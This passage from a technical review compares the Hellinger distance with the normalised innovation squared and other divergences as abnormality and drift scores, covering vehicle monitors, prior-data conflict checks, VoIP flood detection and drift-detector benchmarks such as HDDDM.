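In the four worst settings across both data rates, accuracy was the same to four digits, 0.9764, while the AUC kept falling from 0.78 to 0.70. This is probably because 0.9764 is the share of normal readings. It matches 19 errors in 806 readings, which a monitor that never raised an alarm would make if the stop took up 19 readings. Kanapram and colleagues don't give the number of abnormal readings, so this is a guess. But Thekke Kanapram and colleagues report four readings a second for these vehicles, so 19 readings would last just under five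 seconds, a plausible time for a pedestrian to cross. If the guess is right, the monitor with a perfect link made 14 errors, only five fewer than one that never raised an alarm.

The AUC is only a rough measure here. With 19 abnormal readings, the standard error of an AUC of 0.90 would be about 0.05 if the readings were independent. They all come from one stop, so the real uncertainty is larger.

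The fall in AUC is also oddly large for so few lost packets. A loss of 0.4% is about three packets per lap. Three false alarms among nearly 800 normal readings can lower the AUC by only about 0.004, but it fell by 0.04. Some of the losses must have affected the readings during the stop or disrupted the predictions that followed. Kanapram and colleagues suggest that when the link is poor, each vehicle should score its own data and send only the scores.

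Kanapram and colleagues tested no other score on these data, leaving that comparison to future work in both the 2019 vehicle paper and its longer version. The AUC of 0.904 could therefore reflect the clustering, the filter, the choice of sensors or H, and the simple innovation might have done as well. The vehicles drove the same route in training and testing. The events were a handful of staged manoeuvres, and the AUC figures for lost messages come from a single stop. All of these events were brief. None of the tests included a lasting change, such as a worn motor or a heavier load, which would alter the readings lap after lap.

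### Retraining, and later scores

The group often updated the model after an alarm. Zaal and colleagues clustered the readings that scored as abnormal and added the new clusters and transitions to the model. When they repeated the obstacle test, the score no longer rose during the swerve. The same happened for the U-turn on the full-size vehicle. This is an easy test because the model had just learned these events, but it confirms that the high scores came from gaps in its training data.

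Thekke Kanapram and colleagues extended this to a sequence of stops. The follower stopped first, the monitor raised an alarm, and the follower's model learned the new pattern. Next, both vehicles stopped for a pedestrian in front of the leader, and only the leader's score rose. After another update, a run with pedestrians in two places produced no high peaks. A model that has to adapt to change should behave this way, but emergency stops now count as normal, so an operator who wants to be alerted to every one needs a separate alarm.

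By 2022, Thekke Kanapram and colleagues had stopped using H in this work. For each vehicle, they went back to the innovation. For the pair of vehicles together, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the predicted probabilities of the combined clusters with the probabilities that the readings supported. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they agree, has no upper limit, and depends on the order of the two distributions.

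Krayani applied the same kind of filter to a drone that receives radio commands while a jammer tries to corrupt them. Krayani summed the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions over the clusters, which makes the score symmetric. For the continuous signal, the thesis keeps the overlap integral but reports the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln BC, instead of H.

Using −ln BC instead of H makes no difference to detection. Both rise as BC falls, so they rank any set of readings in the same order and have the same AUC. A threshold of 0.4 on H is a threshold of 0.17 on −ln BC. The score over clusters can affect detection, because it ignores where the signal lies within a cluster and measures only whether the sequence of clusters was likely. Krayani also compared an earlier version of the radio monitor with an energy detector, a standard method that raises an alarm when the received signal is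 too strong. One of the two abnormality scores was more accurate than the energy detector at all four jammer powers (98.4% to almost 100%, against about 96.7%). The other was within 0.2 percentage points of the energy detector's accuracy.

*Interactive Bayesian Generative Models for Abnormality Detection in Vehicular Networks* (2024) uses the same filter without the Hellinger score. It runs a particle filter over the clusters and Kalman filters under it, in a radio base station that tracks the vehicles in its area and the links between them.

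## What the score measures when the distributions are normal

The two scores the Genoa group switched between, the innovation and H, are closely related. When the predictive and evidence distributions are both normal, as they are inside a Kalman filter, we can calculate H from the innovation and the variances of the two distributions.

### The normalised innovation squared

An innovation of 8 units is large or small depending on how big a miss the filter expects. Let P be the variance of the predicted state and R the variance of the sensor's noise, and suppose the sensor reads the state directly. The prediction error and the sensor error are independent, so their variances add, and the innovation has variance P + R if the model is right. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is:

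NIS = innovation² / (P + R)

In the motor example, the predicted standard deviation is 2 and the sensor's is 3, so a miss of 8 gives an NIS of 64/13, or 4.9. With a predicted standard deviation of 20, the same miss gives 0.16.

For several quantities at once, a covariance matrix replaces P + R, and correlations matter. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of an error of 0.2 m in each of two directions. If the errors are independent with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.5 m, the squared normalised error is 4.16. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2 m and a correlation of 0.9, it is only 1.05, because positively correlated errors usually have the same sign, as these do. With the same correlation, an error of +0.2 m in one direction and −0.2 m in the other gives 20.

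Or (2025) explains in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* that the NIS of a correct filter follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The sum has one variable for each measured quantity, so the average NIS equals the number of measured quantities. For one quantity, the NIS of a correct filter exceeds 3.84 on 5% of readings and 6.63 on 1%. The threshold comes from a standard table, so nobody has to collect data to set it. *The ReSWARM Microgravity Flight Experiments* (2023) describes robots that applied the test to six measured accelerations and discarded any reading whose NIS was above the 99% point, 16.8.

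The average NIS over many readings is a check on the filter itself. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that this check requires only the readings, not the true state. The average, divided by the number of measured quantities, should be close to 1. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), a value above 1 means the filter is overconfident or biased, and a value below 1 means it is too cautious. With 100 independent readings of one quantity, a correct filter's average falls between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95% of the time. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) uses both an upper and a lower limit, so a filter can also fail because its average is too low.

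### From NIS to H

In the formula for two normal distributions, the gap between the means is now the innovation and the variances are P and R, so the exponent is −NIS/4:

BC = C × exp(−NIS/4), where C = √(2√(PR) / (P + R))

H = √(1 − C × exp(−NIS/4))

C is the spread factor, which is 1 when the two standard deviations are equal. The same relation holds for several quantities if C is the spread factor for covariance matrices.

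If a Kalman filter's noise settings don't change, P usually settles to a constant, and then C is constant too. From then on, H rises exactly when NIS rises, so the two rank all readings in the same order and have the same AUC. Each threshold on H corresponds to a threshold on NIS of 4 ln(C / (1 − H²)), so testing H is equivalent to the NIS test that engineers have used for decades.

The rankings can differ only when C changes from one reading to the next. This can happen in the vehicle monitors, where each combined state may have its own variance. It also happens when readings go missing. Suppose the motor filter has settled at P = 4 and R = 9, and its state follows a random walk (each change is independent of the last). After 100 missing readings, P has grown to 127. The next reading will have an H of at least 0.54, even if it matches the prediction exactly. NIS, which accounts for the wider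 uncertainty, would be 0 for an exact match.

### The offset from unequal spreads

When the reading equals the prediction, NIS is 0 but H is √(1 − C). In that case, if one standard deviation is ten times the other, C is 0.445 and H is 0.745. In the next table, the sensor's standard deviation is fixed at 3 and the prediction's varies.

| Predicted standard deviation | NIS for a miss of 8 | H for a miss of 8 | H for an exact prediction |
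|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.92 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A vaguer prediction always lowers NIS, but it lowers H only up to a point and then raises it. For a miss of 8, H is lowest when the prediction's standard deviation is about 8. In the last row, the reading is exactly where the model predicted, but H is 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 for a sharp model that missed by 2.2 of its expected standard deviations.

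When a sensor is already more precise than the prediction, improving it raises the minimum H. If the predicted standard deviation is 2 and the sensor's is 0.02, H is at least about 0.93 for every reading. If the sensor's is 0.002, H is at least about 0.98. As R tends to 0, the evidence distribution shrinks to a point and H tends to 1 whatever the reading. A bank knows the amount of a card payment exactly, so comparing one payment with a continuous predictive distribution always gives an H of 1. NIS instead tends to the squared miss divided by P, so it still depends on the reading. The formula for H is symmetric in P and R, so the same problem occurs when the model is much more precise than the sensor. If the model predicts power with a standard deviation of 0.03 units and the sensor's is 3, H is again at least about 0.93.

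The offset adds no new information about the world, because P comes from the filter, R comes from the sensor's specification, and neither depends on the latest reading. (P can depend on earlier readings in a filter that switches between motion models.) The spread factor therefore compares two assumptions, and the latest reading affects H only through NIS.

Dividing BC by C before computing H removes the offset. The result, √(1 − exp(−NIS/4)), still runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for an exact prediction. Its only advantage over NIS is its scale.

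### What a threshold of 0.4 implies

The formula lets us test the threshold of 0.4 that Kanapram and colleagues used for their vehicles. This inference assumes normal errors, a single measured quantity, and a filter with the correct noise figures. Equal spreads (P = R) are the most favourable case, because the offset is then zero. H then exceeds 0.4 when exp(−NIS/4) is below 0.84, which happens when NIS is above 0.70. A correct model exceeds that NIS on about 40% of readings. A false alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold of about 0.79 for H, and 1% requires 0.90.

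Unequal spreads raise the false alarm rate further. In this table the model is still exactly right.

| Ratio of the two standard deviations | Lowest possible H | Readings with H above 0.4 | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 46% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 62% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 100% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 100% | 0.91 |

Once one standard deviation is more than about 2.4 times the other, every reading sets off the alarm.

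A correct model with equal spreads would have an average H of 0.36, and unequal spreads would make it higher. Kanapram and colleagues reported an average of about 0.2 in normal driving. Under the same assumptions, this implies that the real innovations were only about half as large as the filter predicted, with an average NIS near 0.27 instead of 1. The filter's noise figures were probably too high. If so, the threshold of 0.4 was usable only because of that error, since correcting the figures would raise the expected share of normal readings above 0.4 from about 11% to 40%.

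Selection is another possible explanation. Many trackers discard readings with a high NIS, which is called gating. As Or shows, the accepted readings then have an average NIS below the textbook value even when the filter is perfect, and the shrinkage depends only on the gate and the number of measured quantities. For one quantity and a gate that passes 95% of readings, the average NIS drops to 0.76 and the average H to 0.33, which isn't nearly enough to explain 0.2. Picking the closest of several candidate readings lowers the average further, as Or also proves. Something similar could happen in a particle filter if the score came from the particles whose predictions fitted best. We can't rule this out without knowing the group's rule for combining particles.

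The same bias can harm a self-tuning filter. If the filter estimates its noise only from accepted readings, the estimate is too low, so the gate tightens and rejects more valid readings. Or's remedy is to divide each accepted NIS by the known shrinkage factor. In a simulated tracking problem, this kept the estimated noise close to the true value, while uncorrected tuning did not.

### More quantities, higher scores

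For a correct model with d measured quantities, the chi-squared distribution gives an exact average for BC:

average BC = C × (2/3)^(d/2)

Each additional quantity multiplies the average overlap by √(2/3), about 0.82, even if the prediction for that quantity is right. The figures below are for equal spreads, so C is 1.

| Quantities | Average BC | Average H | Readings with H above 0.4 | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
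|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 40% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 71% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.93 | over 99.9% | 0.995 |

With ten quantities, H is about 0.93 when nothing is wrong. The readings that matter fall between 0.995 and 1, so an operator would see a flat line near the top of a plot.

Unequal spreads compound in the same way. If the two standard deviations differ by a factor of 2 in each of ten independent quantities, C falls from 0.89 for one quantity to 0.33 for all ten. H is then at least 0.82, even if all ten predicted means are exact.

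H grows with the number of quantities compared, which affects how to read the vehicle results because the best monitor used two, steering and power. If it compared both, a correct filter would have averaged at least 0.53, and an average of 0.2 would mean innovations about a third of the expected size. For the same reason, H from a monitor with two sensors isn't comparable with H from a monitor with three. NIS also grows with the number of quantities, but using the chi-squared table for the right number corrects for this.

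### Conflict between a prior and the data

Bayesian statisticians have studied the same comparison. They treat the predicted state as a prior and the reading as the source of a likelihood, and they call a serious mismatch between the two a prior-data conflict.

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, considered something close to H but did not adopt it. They argue that checking whether the best-fitting state lies in the tail of the prior isn't enough, since a wide likelihood could still overlap the prior a good deal. Comparing the region the prior favours with the region the likelihood favours would be better, but they saw no clear way to measure the overlap. BC is one way to measure it, though it leaves open how much overlap to expect when nothing is wrong.

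They work out which data the prior and the sensor model together predict, then measure how surprising the actual data are. In the normal case, they divide the gap between the data and the prior mean by the square root of the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. The square of that ratio is NIS. Their p-value, the probability of data at least this surprising when there is no conflict, is 0.027 for the motor example and would be 0.69 if the predicted standard deviation were 20.

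The two methods disagree most about vague priors. As the prior variance grows without limit, Evans and Moshonov's p-value tends to 1, because a prior that treats all values as equally likely can't conflict with any of them. H also tends to 1, but for H that means maximum mismatch.

Their example with ten yes-or-no observations shows that this isn't peculiar to normal distributions. With a prior that puts the rate of "yes" at around 20%, nine yeses give a p-value of 0.0001 and one yes gives 0.74. H leads to the same conclusion, at 0.99 and 0.26, if we rescale the likelihood to have an area of 1 over all rates from 0 to 1. If the prior instead treats all rates as equally likely, the p-value is 1 for every possible outcome, so there is never a conflict, but H is always at least 0.44.

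Rescaling the likelihood also requires choosing a scale for the unknown quantity, and H depends on that choice. For one yes, we could spread the likelihood evenly over the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no, instead of over the rate. With the same prior and data, H then rises from 0.26 to 0.50. Gåsemyr (2014), in *Uniformity of node level conflict measures in Bayesian hierarchical models*, discusses this dependence for related measures and recommends a scale on which the data equal the unknown quantity plus noise of a fixed shape. A sensor that reads the state directly with constant noise already has such a scale, but a count or a percentage does not.

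Anthony O'Hagan proposed an overlap check in 2003 that draws the two curves with the same height and measures how high they cross. For normal distributions, the resulting score is the squared gap divided by the square of the *sum of the standard deviations*. Dahl, Gåsemyr and Natvig (2005), in *A robust conflict measure of internal inconsistencies in Bayesian hierarchical models*, showed that this gives unreliable false alarm rates. With a cut-off of 3.84, the rate is about 0.6% when the spreads are equal and approaches 5% when one is much larger than the other. They replaced the denominator with the sum of the variances, which gives NIS again. A fixed threshold on H has the same weakness. At a threshold of 0.4, its false alarm rate rises from 40% to 100% as the spreads become more different.

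The choice of distance matters much less after calibration. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* measures how far the data move the prior, using the Rényi divergences, a family of distances with an adjustable order. It then compares the result with the values expected when prior and data agree. At order ½, the divergence is −2 ln BC between the prior and the posterior (the state estimate after the reading), so this check includes a version of H that compares the filter's estimates before and after correction. In the normal case, every order gives the same p-value as Evans and Moshonov's check.

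The orders no longer agree when the distributions are not normal. For yes-or-no data and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the infinite-order divergence flags a conflict when nearly all the answers are the same. Its creators call this strange, since that prior seems to rule nothing out.

For a monitor whose distributions aren't normal, Gåsemyr describes a check that needs only samples. It draws many values from the prior and as many from the rescaled likelihood, pairs them, and counts how often the likelihood draw is larger. A share near 0% or 100% means conflict. In the motor example the share is 98.7%, which corresponds to the p-value of 0.027.

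### Where the two scores differ in practice

NIS can favor a vague prediction over a precise one that misses by less. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) shows an uncertain measurement scoring better than a more precise one that is closer to the track. The same can happen with the motor model's predictions. A prediction with a standard deviation of 20 that misses by 8 has an NIS of 0.16, while one with a standard deviation of 2 that misses by 2 has an NIS of 0.31. H is 0.69 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so it ranks the second as the better fit, as most operators would.

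So there is some case for using H to detect when a model has become too vague to be useful. But the filter computes P before the reading arrives, and an alarm on P alone would detect this without also responding to unexpected readings. When H rises, an operator can't tell whether the reading was unexpected, the prediction became vaguer, or the sensor became more precise. Showing NIS and P side by side lets the operator tell these causes apart.

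Neither score detects slow changes well. Vaswani (2007), in *Additive Change Detection in Nonlinear Systems With Unknown Change Parameters*, notes that scores based on tracking error catch sudden changes, which make the filter lose track, but often miss slow ones. The motor filter corrects its estimate by 31% of each innovation. If the true power starts to climb by 0.5 units per reading, the prediction settles about 1.6 units behind. After 100 readings the power has risen by 50 units, but the share of readings with an NIS above 3.84 has risen only from 5% to about 7%. H does no better, because P and R have stayed the same. Vaswani's alternative compares the filter's current estimate with the state the unchanged model would predict without the corrections from recent readings.

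The spread factor becomes useful when both spreads come from data. *The Perfect Marriage and Much More* (2016) cites a 1967 study by Thomas Kailath that compared the Bhattacharyya distance with a divergence related to Kullback and Leibler's. The two gave similar results for telling apart random signals with different means, but the Bhattacharyya distance did better when the signals differed in covariance. If the readings in two windows have the same mean but standard deviations of 2 and 4, comparing the means shows no difference, while H is 0.32.

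## Comparing windows of data with a reference

When both distributions come from data, the monitor sorts the readings from the two windows into the same bins and computes H from the share of each window's readings in each bin, as in the speed example. Even when nothing has changed, chance keeps H somewhat above 0, by an amount that depends on the window size and the number of bins. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) works out this amount for related scores.

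Categorical variables don't need to be binned, because each category serves as a bin. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a monitor that uses H for categorical variables, such as the scanner's model name, and the Wasserstein distance for continuous ones. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. H does not depend on the order of the bins, so a shift into the next bin can count as much as a shift into the farthest one.

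Most models have many inputs, or features. A joint histogram of ten features with 30 bins each would have about 590 trillion cells, nearly all of them empty. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes this exponential growth in cells with the number of features as the main limit on H and similar distances, and cites a survey that recommended H for one feature or a few. In practice, detectors compute H for each feature separately and average the results, which misses changes in how the features vary together.

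### What to use as the reference

The choice of reference determines which changes the monitor can detect. Comparing each window with a histogram of the training data shows whether recent inputs still resemble the ones the model learned from. Because this reference is fixed, even slow drift eventually produces a large distance. But if the inputs settle into a new pattern, the alarm continues until someone retrains the model or replaces the reference.

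A histogram of the model's outputs responds only to changes that affect its predictions, and one histogram is enough even for a model with 500 inputs. A reference histogram built from recent normal data follows daily and seasonal patterns, but slow drift gradually becomes part of it.

A detector can also work without a separate reference. Hinder and colleagues show that drift is present exactly when the data depend statistically on time, so a detector can test for that dependence instead of comparing two windows.

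### Monitoring a classifier's outputs

In *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance*, Cieslak and Chawla (2007) monitored both the inputs and the outputs of classifiers. They trained four kinds of classifier on half of each of nine data sets, kept 20% for validation, and treated the remaining 30% as new data. A validation set is a better reference for outputs than the training data, because classifiers tend to be overconfident about examples they were trained on. Cieslak and Chawla then altered the new data by deleting a quarter or half of its rows, chosen either at random or for having the highest values of one feature.

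For the outputs, they used the Kruskal–Wallis test instead of H. It ranks all the output probabilities together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher than the other. Random deletion barely affected the result, while selective deletion changed it sharply. The results also closely followed those of a separate test on the classifiers' accuracy, so the outputs gave much of the same warning without the true labels that the accuracy test requires.

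Cieslak and Chawla next used H to find which features had changed. The average H per feature rose far more after selective deletion than after random deletion. They also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two data sets in the share of readings below any given value. On a mammography data set, cutting the top values from any one of the six features made all six fail this test. That confirms a change but doesn't locate it, so they recommend H for locating it. On company financial data, 40% of the features failed before any tampering, because the training and test data came from different two-year periods. The software package *Model Monitor* includes both measures and uses the KS test to separate chance fluctuations from systematic changes. Cieslak and Chawla's 2009 article, *A framework for monitoring classifiers’ performance*, extends the work to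 covariate shift and to changes in the frequency of each class.

H is also worth using on the outputs. Suppose a classifier used to give probabilities near 0.5 and now gives 0.1 to half the cases and 0.9 to the other half. The old and new probabilities have the same average rank, so the Kruskal–Wallis test doesn't detect the change, but their histograms don't overlap, so H is 1.

A classifier's outputs can also show what kind of change has happened. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes black box shift detection, in which the user first measures how often the classifier confuses each class with the others. For example, a classifier might flag 90% of fraudulent payments and 5% of honest ones. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, it flags 5.85% of all payments. If the flagged share rises to 9.25%, the fraudulent share has risen to 5%. This calculation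 works only if fraudulent and honest payments still look as they did before.

### Detecting floods of telephone calls

*Detecting VoIP Floods Using the Hellinger Distance* (Sengar, Wang and colleagues, 2008) uses recent normal traffic as the reference for protecting internet telephone servers. An ordinary call produces four signalling messages. The caller sends an INVITE, the other phone accepts with a 200 OK, the caller confirms with an ACK, and one of them hangs up with a BYE. In normal traffic, each type makes up about a quarter of the messages, however busy the network is. An attacker who floods the server with INVITEs and never completes the calls changes these shares.

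Every ten seconds, the monitor compares the latest shares with those of the previous two minutes. If the distance is below the threshold, the new readings join the reference and the oldest ten seconds of readings drop out. The threshold also changes over time. For INVITE floods, it is 20 times a running average of recent distances, plus a running estimate of how much they vary.

Sengar and colleagues report the sum of the squared differences, which is 2H². Their typical threshold of 0.02 therefore corresponds to H = 0.10, and the highest value they saw in normal call traffic, 0.008, corresponds to H = 0.06.

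Their test network carried about 50 calls a second, or 500 of each type of message every ten seconds. We can use these rates to estimate how a flood should change H. The detection counts in the table are from an earlier paper by the same group, *Fast Detection of Denial-of-Service Attacks on IP Telephony* (2006).

| Fake INVITEs per second | Share of INVITEs | Expected H | Floods detected |
|---|---|---|---|
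| 50 | 40% | 0.11 | 20 of 25 |
| 75 | 45% | 0.15 | 25 of 25 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.18 | 25 of 25 |
| 500 | 79% | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |

In an example with 500 fake INVITEs a second, the measured H was 0.42, close to the estimate. The slowest flood barely exceeds the threshold even when it fills the whole window, which probably explains the five misses. Those misses matter less because two commercial servers the group looked at could handle about 100 calls a second, roughly the combined rate of the real calls and the slow flood.

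The method did about as well on floods of SYN messages, which open ordinary internet connections. It detected 28 of 30 floods at 50 messages a second and all floods at 100 or more. In both sets of tests, 84% of detections came 13 to 18 seconds after the flood began, and the rest came after 10 seconds.

The group reports no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because they chose the multipliers to keep the threshold above every value in the one-hour normal recording. The monitor also ignores total volume, so a flood that keeps all four messages in their usual proportions leaves H near 0.

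### The detector of Ditzler and Polikar

Ditzler and Polikar (2011), in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments*, designed the best-known general detector of this kind, the Hellinger distance drift detection method (HDDDM). The data arrive in batches, and the first batch is the reference. For each new batch, the detector does the following:

1. It makes a histogram of each feature for the new batch and another for the reference. The number of bins is the square root of the number of readings in the batch, rounded down, so a batch of 1,000 gets 31 bins.
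2. It computes the Hellinger distance for each feature and averages over the features.
3. It subtracts the previous batch's distance from this one.
4. It takes the sizes of these differences since the last alarm, ignoring their signs, and calculates their mean and standard deviation. The threshold is the mean plus γ standard deviations, where the user chooses γ.
5. If the size of the new difference exceeds the threshold, it raises an alarm and the new batch replaces the reference. Otherwise, it adds the new batch's counts to the reference.

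The formula omits the factor of one half, which doesn't affect detection here because the threshold is computed from the same distances and scales with them. The detector needs only the reference histograms, the last distance and the past differences, not the old readings.

Suppose the distances so far are 0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11. The absolute differences between consecutive distances are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.0125 and a standard deviation of 0.005. With γ = 1, the threshold is 0.0175. If the next distance is 0.19, the difference is 0.08 and the detector raises an alarm. But if the distances rise steadily from 0.10 to 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, every difference is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0, and no difference exceeds the threshold. The detector tests for jumps in the distance, so it can miss a steady drift of any size.

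The method also needs a few batches to estimate a threshold. According to the documentation of Menelaus, an open-source library that includes the method, the original version cannot raise an alarm until the third batch after the start or a reset. Menelaus can begin earlier by resampling the reference to estimate how much the distance varies.

Step 4 raises a false alarm when nothing has changed but the size of a new difference exceeds the threshold. If the differences follow a normal distribution centred on 0, this happens about 16% of the time with γ = 1 and 4.5% with γ = 2.

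Ditzler and Polikar also offer a second threshold, which replaces γ with a value from the t-distribution and divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of batches since the last alarm. This division is the usual way to calculate the uncertainty of an average, but the detector tests a single new difference. False alarms therefore become more likely the longer the process stays stable, because the margin shrinks as batches accumulate and the threshold approaches the mean, which differences from an unchanged process exceed more than 40% of the time.

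### The rotating checkerboard

Ditzler and Polikar tested the detector on artificial data where they knew when each change happened. Points are scattered over a checkerboard, and a point's class depends on the colour of its square. The board turns by 0.449 radians (about 26 degrees) about every 20 steps, which gives 15 different concepts over 300 steps, counting the starting position.

The next table shows averages over ten trials. The detector processed the points of each class separately, except in the last column, where it received all the points together without class labels. Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false alarm rate.

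| Threshold | Sensitivity, class 1 | Specificity, class 1 | Specificity, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| γ = 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| γ = 2 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| t-statistic, 5% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

With γ = 1, the detector found nearly all the changes. A specificity of 0.98 over about 285 unchanged steps still means five or six false alarms per run, compared with 14 or 15 correct alarms. For the other class, sensitivity was 0.94 with γ = 1 and 0.58 with γ = 2.

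The last column can't show any sensitivity, because without labels the points look the same before and after each turn, spread evenly over the board. Turning the board moves the boundaries between the classes, so the histograms of the class 1 points change, and any classifier trained on the old position makes many mistakes. In the terms used earlier, this is real drift without virtual drift.

In another of their examples, two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class, move around a circle on opposite sides. After half a turn, each cluster is where the other started. A classifier trained at the start would get nearly everything wrong, but the Hellinger distance for the whole data set is back at its minimum.

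The sensitivity of 0.97 therefore depends on having the correct label for every point, but many monitors are used because labels arrive late or never. Without labels and with γ = 1, the detector raised a false alarm on about 13% of steps, fairly close to the 16% estimated above.

The false alarm rate for the separate classes was much lower, at 2%, probably because of a detail of the threshold formula. The sum in step 4 starts with the batch that set off the last alarm, so the large jump that caused the alarm becomes part of the next threshold. This raises the mean and the standard deviation, which prevents false alarms for a while. With γ = 2, it probably also hides some real changes.

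### Jensen–Shannon and Kolmogorov–Smirnov versions

Ditzler and Polikar did not compare their method with other detectors. *An Empirical Analysis of Data Drift Detection Techniques in Machine Learning Systems* (Helfstein and Braghetto, 2024) tested it with γ = 1 against two alternatives on 16 data streams. The first used the same procedure with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, in place of the Hellinger distance. The second raised an alarm when a KS test found a significant difference in any feature, after correcting for the number of features.

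After each alarm, they retrained a simple classifier on the latest batch alone. Between alarms, it kept learning from every batch. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. These are some of the results for batches of 1,000, with each entry giving the number of alarms and then the F1 score. The KS column uses a 5% significance level.

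| Stream | Batches | No detector | Hellinger | Jensen–Shannon | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER (artificial) | 50 | 0.576 | 12; 0.864 | 12; 0.864 | 0; 0.576 |
| Electricity prices | 45 | 0.452 | 5; 0.481 | 7; 0.485 | 45; 0.559 |
| Telescope, sorted by one feature | 19 | 0.518 | 3; 0.907 | 3; 0.907 | 19; 0.964 |
| Insects, abrupt change | 79 | 0.458 | 19; 0.464 | 19; 0.464 | 43; 0.522 |

The Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon versions had the same F1 to three decimals on 11 of the 16 streams, and their scores never differed by more than 0.013. This is expected, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence nearly equals H² when two distributions are close. In the first speed example, the two are 0.00782 and 0.00784.

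At this batch size, the KS version had a higher F1 than the Hellinger version on 11 streams, a lower F1 on four, and the same F1 on one. But F1 after retraining is a poor measure of detection. On the electricity data, the KS test raised an alarm on every batch, so the classifier retrained every time, which doesn't require a monitor.

The STAGGER result is even less convincing, although it looks like the Hellinger detector's greatest success. In this stream, as in the checkerboard, the rule that assigns the classes changes but the distribution of the inputs does not. The detector used only the inputs, so all 12 of its alarms were false. They helped because retraining at almost any time after the rule changed was better than not retraining.

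Helfstein and Braghetto used four streams of this kind, with 200 batches in total. The Hellinger detector raised alarms on 33 batches (16.5%), close to the 16% that the threshold formula implies. The KS version raised alarms on nine (4.5%), close to the 5% it was set to allow.

The opposite weakness appears in the telescope data. Helfstein and Braghetto sorted the data by one feature, so the inputs changed in every batch. The KS version raised an alarm each time, while the Hellinger version raised three alarms. The KS version tests the distance itself, which stays large under a steady drift, but the Hellinger version tests only how much the distance has changed since the last batch.

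The benefit of retraining also depends on the performance measure. With the Hellinger detector, F1 rose on nine of the ten insect streams, but the classifier's AUC fell on seven of them.

### Other benchmarks

Recent benchmarks often leave out the Hellinger detector. Singh's comparison of five detectors does not include it, and neither does *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), which covers 14. Such comparisons do include HDDM, an unrelated method with a similar name that uses Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far an average is likely to differ from its expected value by chance.

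That 2026 benchmark confirms the checkerboard result on other data. ABCD(X), a detector that uses only the inputs, scored 0.98 out of 1 when the change permuted the features and 0 when it swapped the classes. Using labels doesn't guarantee success either, since the best score on the class swap was only 0.37, from SEED.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026) found no detector that was best at everything. ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of a sliding window, detected the most real changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. Two older methods, DDM and Page–Hinkley, raised few false alarms but responded more slowly.

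Drift detection is often impractical because it requires labels. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) note in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* that most published algorithms need the true class immediately. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, describes a label-free method that its developer tested against HDDDM and several detectors that use labels. The method worked but did not outperform the detectors that use labels. The survey also covers a 2021 detector that uses the Bhattacharyya distance. Classifiers that relied on it were more accurate than those that relied on six other detectors, and its results were slightly better for abrupt changes than for gradual ones. As with Helfstein and Braghetto's F1 scores, accuracy after retraining may be higher partly because a detector raises alarms frequently.

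Histograms of the raw inputs are of little use for images and text, because the same pixel or word position plays a different role in each input. In *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real Time*, Greco et al. (2025) instead monitor the internal representations that a deep network computes from each input. Their detector, DriftLens, outperformed earlier ones in 15 of 17 use cases and took at most 0.2 seconds, regardless of the amount of data.

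## Does normalised, bounded data call for the Hellinger distance?

Helfstein and Braghetto got almost the same results whether their detector used the Hellinger distance (H) or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a designer needs some other reason to prefer H. Kanapram and colleagues gave one for their vehicle monitor. H applies only to vectors without negative elements, and they had scaled their sensor data to between 0 and 1, so they concluded that H suited these data better than other distances. They also mentioned that H is symmetric, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their paper on lost data packets, they gave the scaling as their only reason. H can be a reasonable choice, but scaling the data this way only makes H usable and doesn't show that it is better than other distances.

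### What the cited source says

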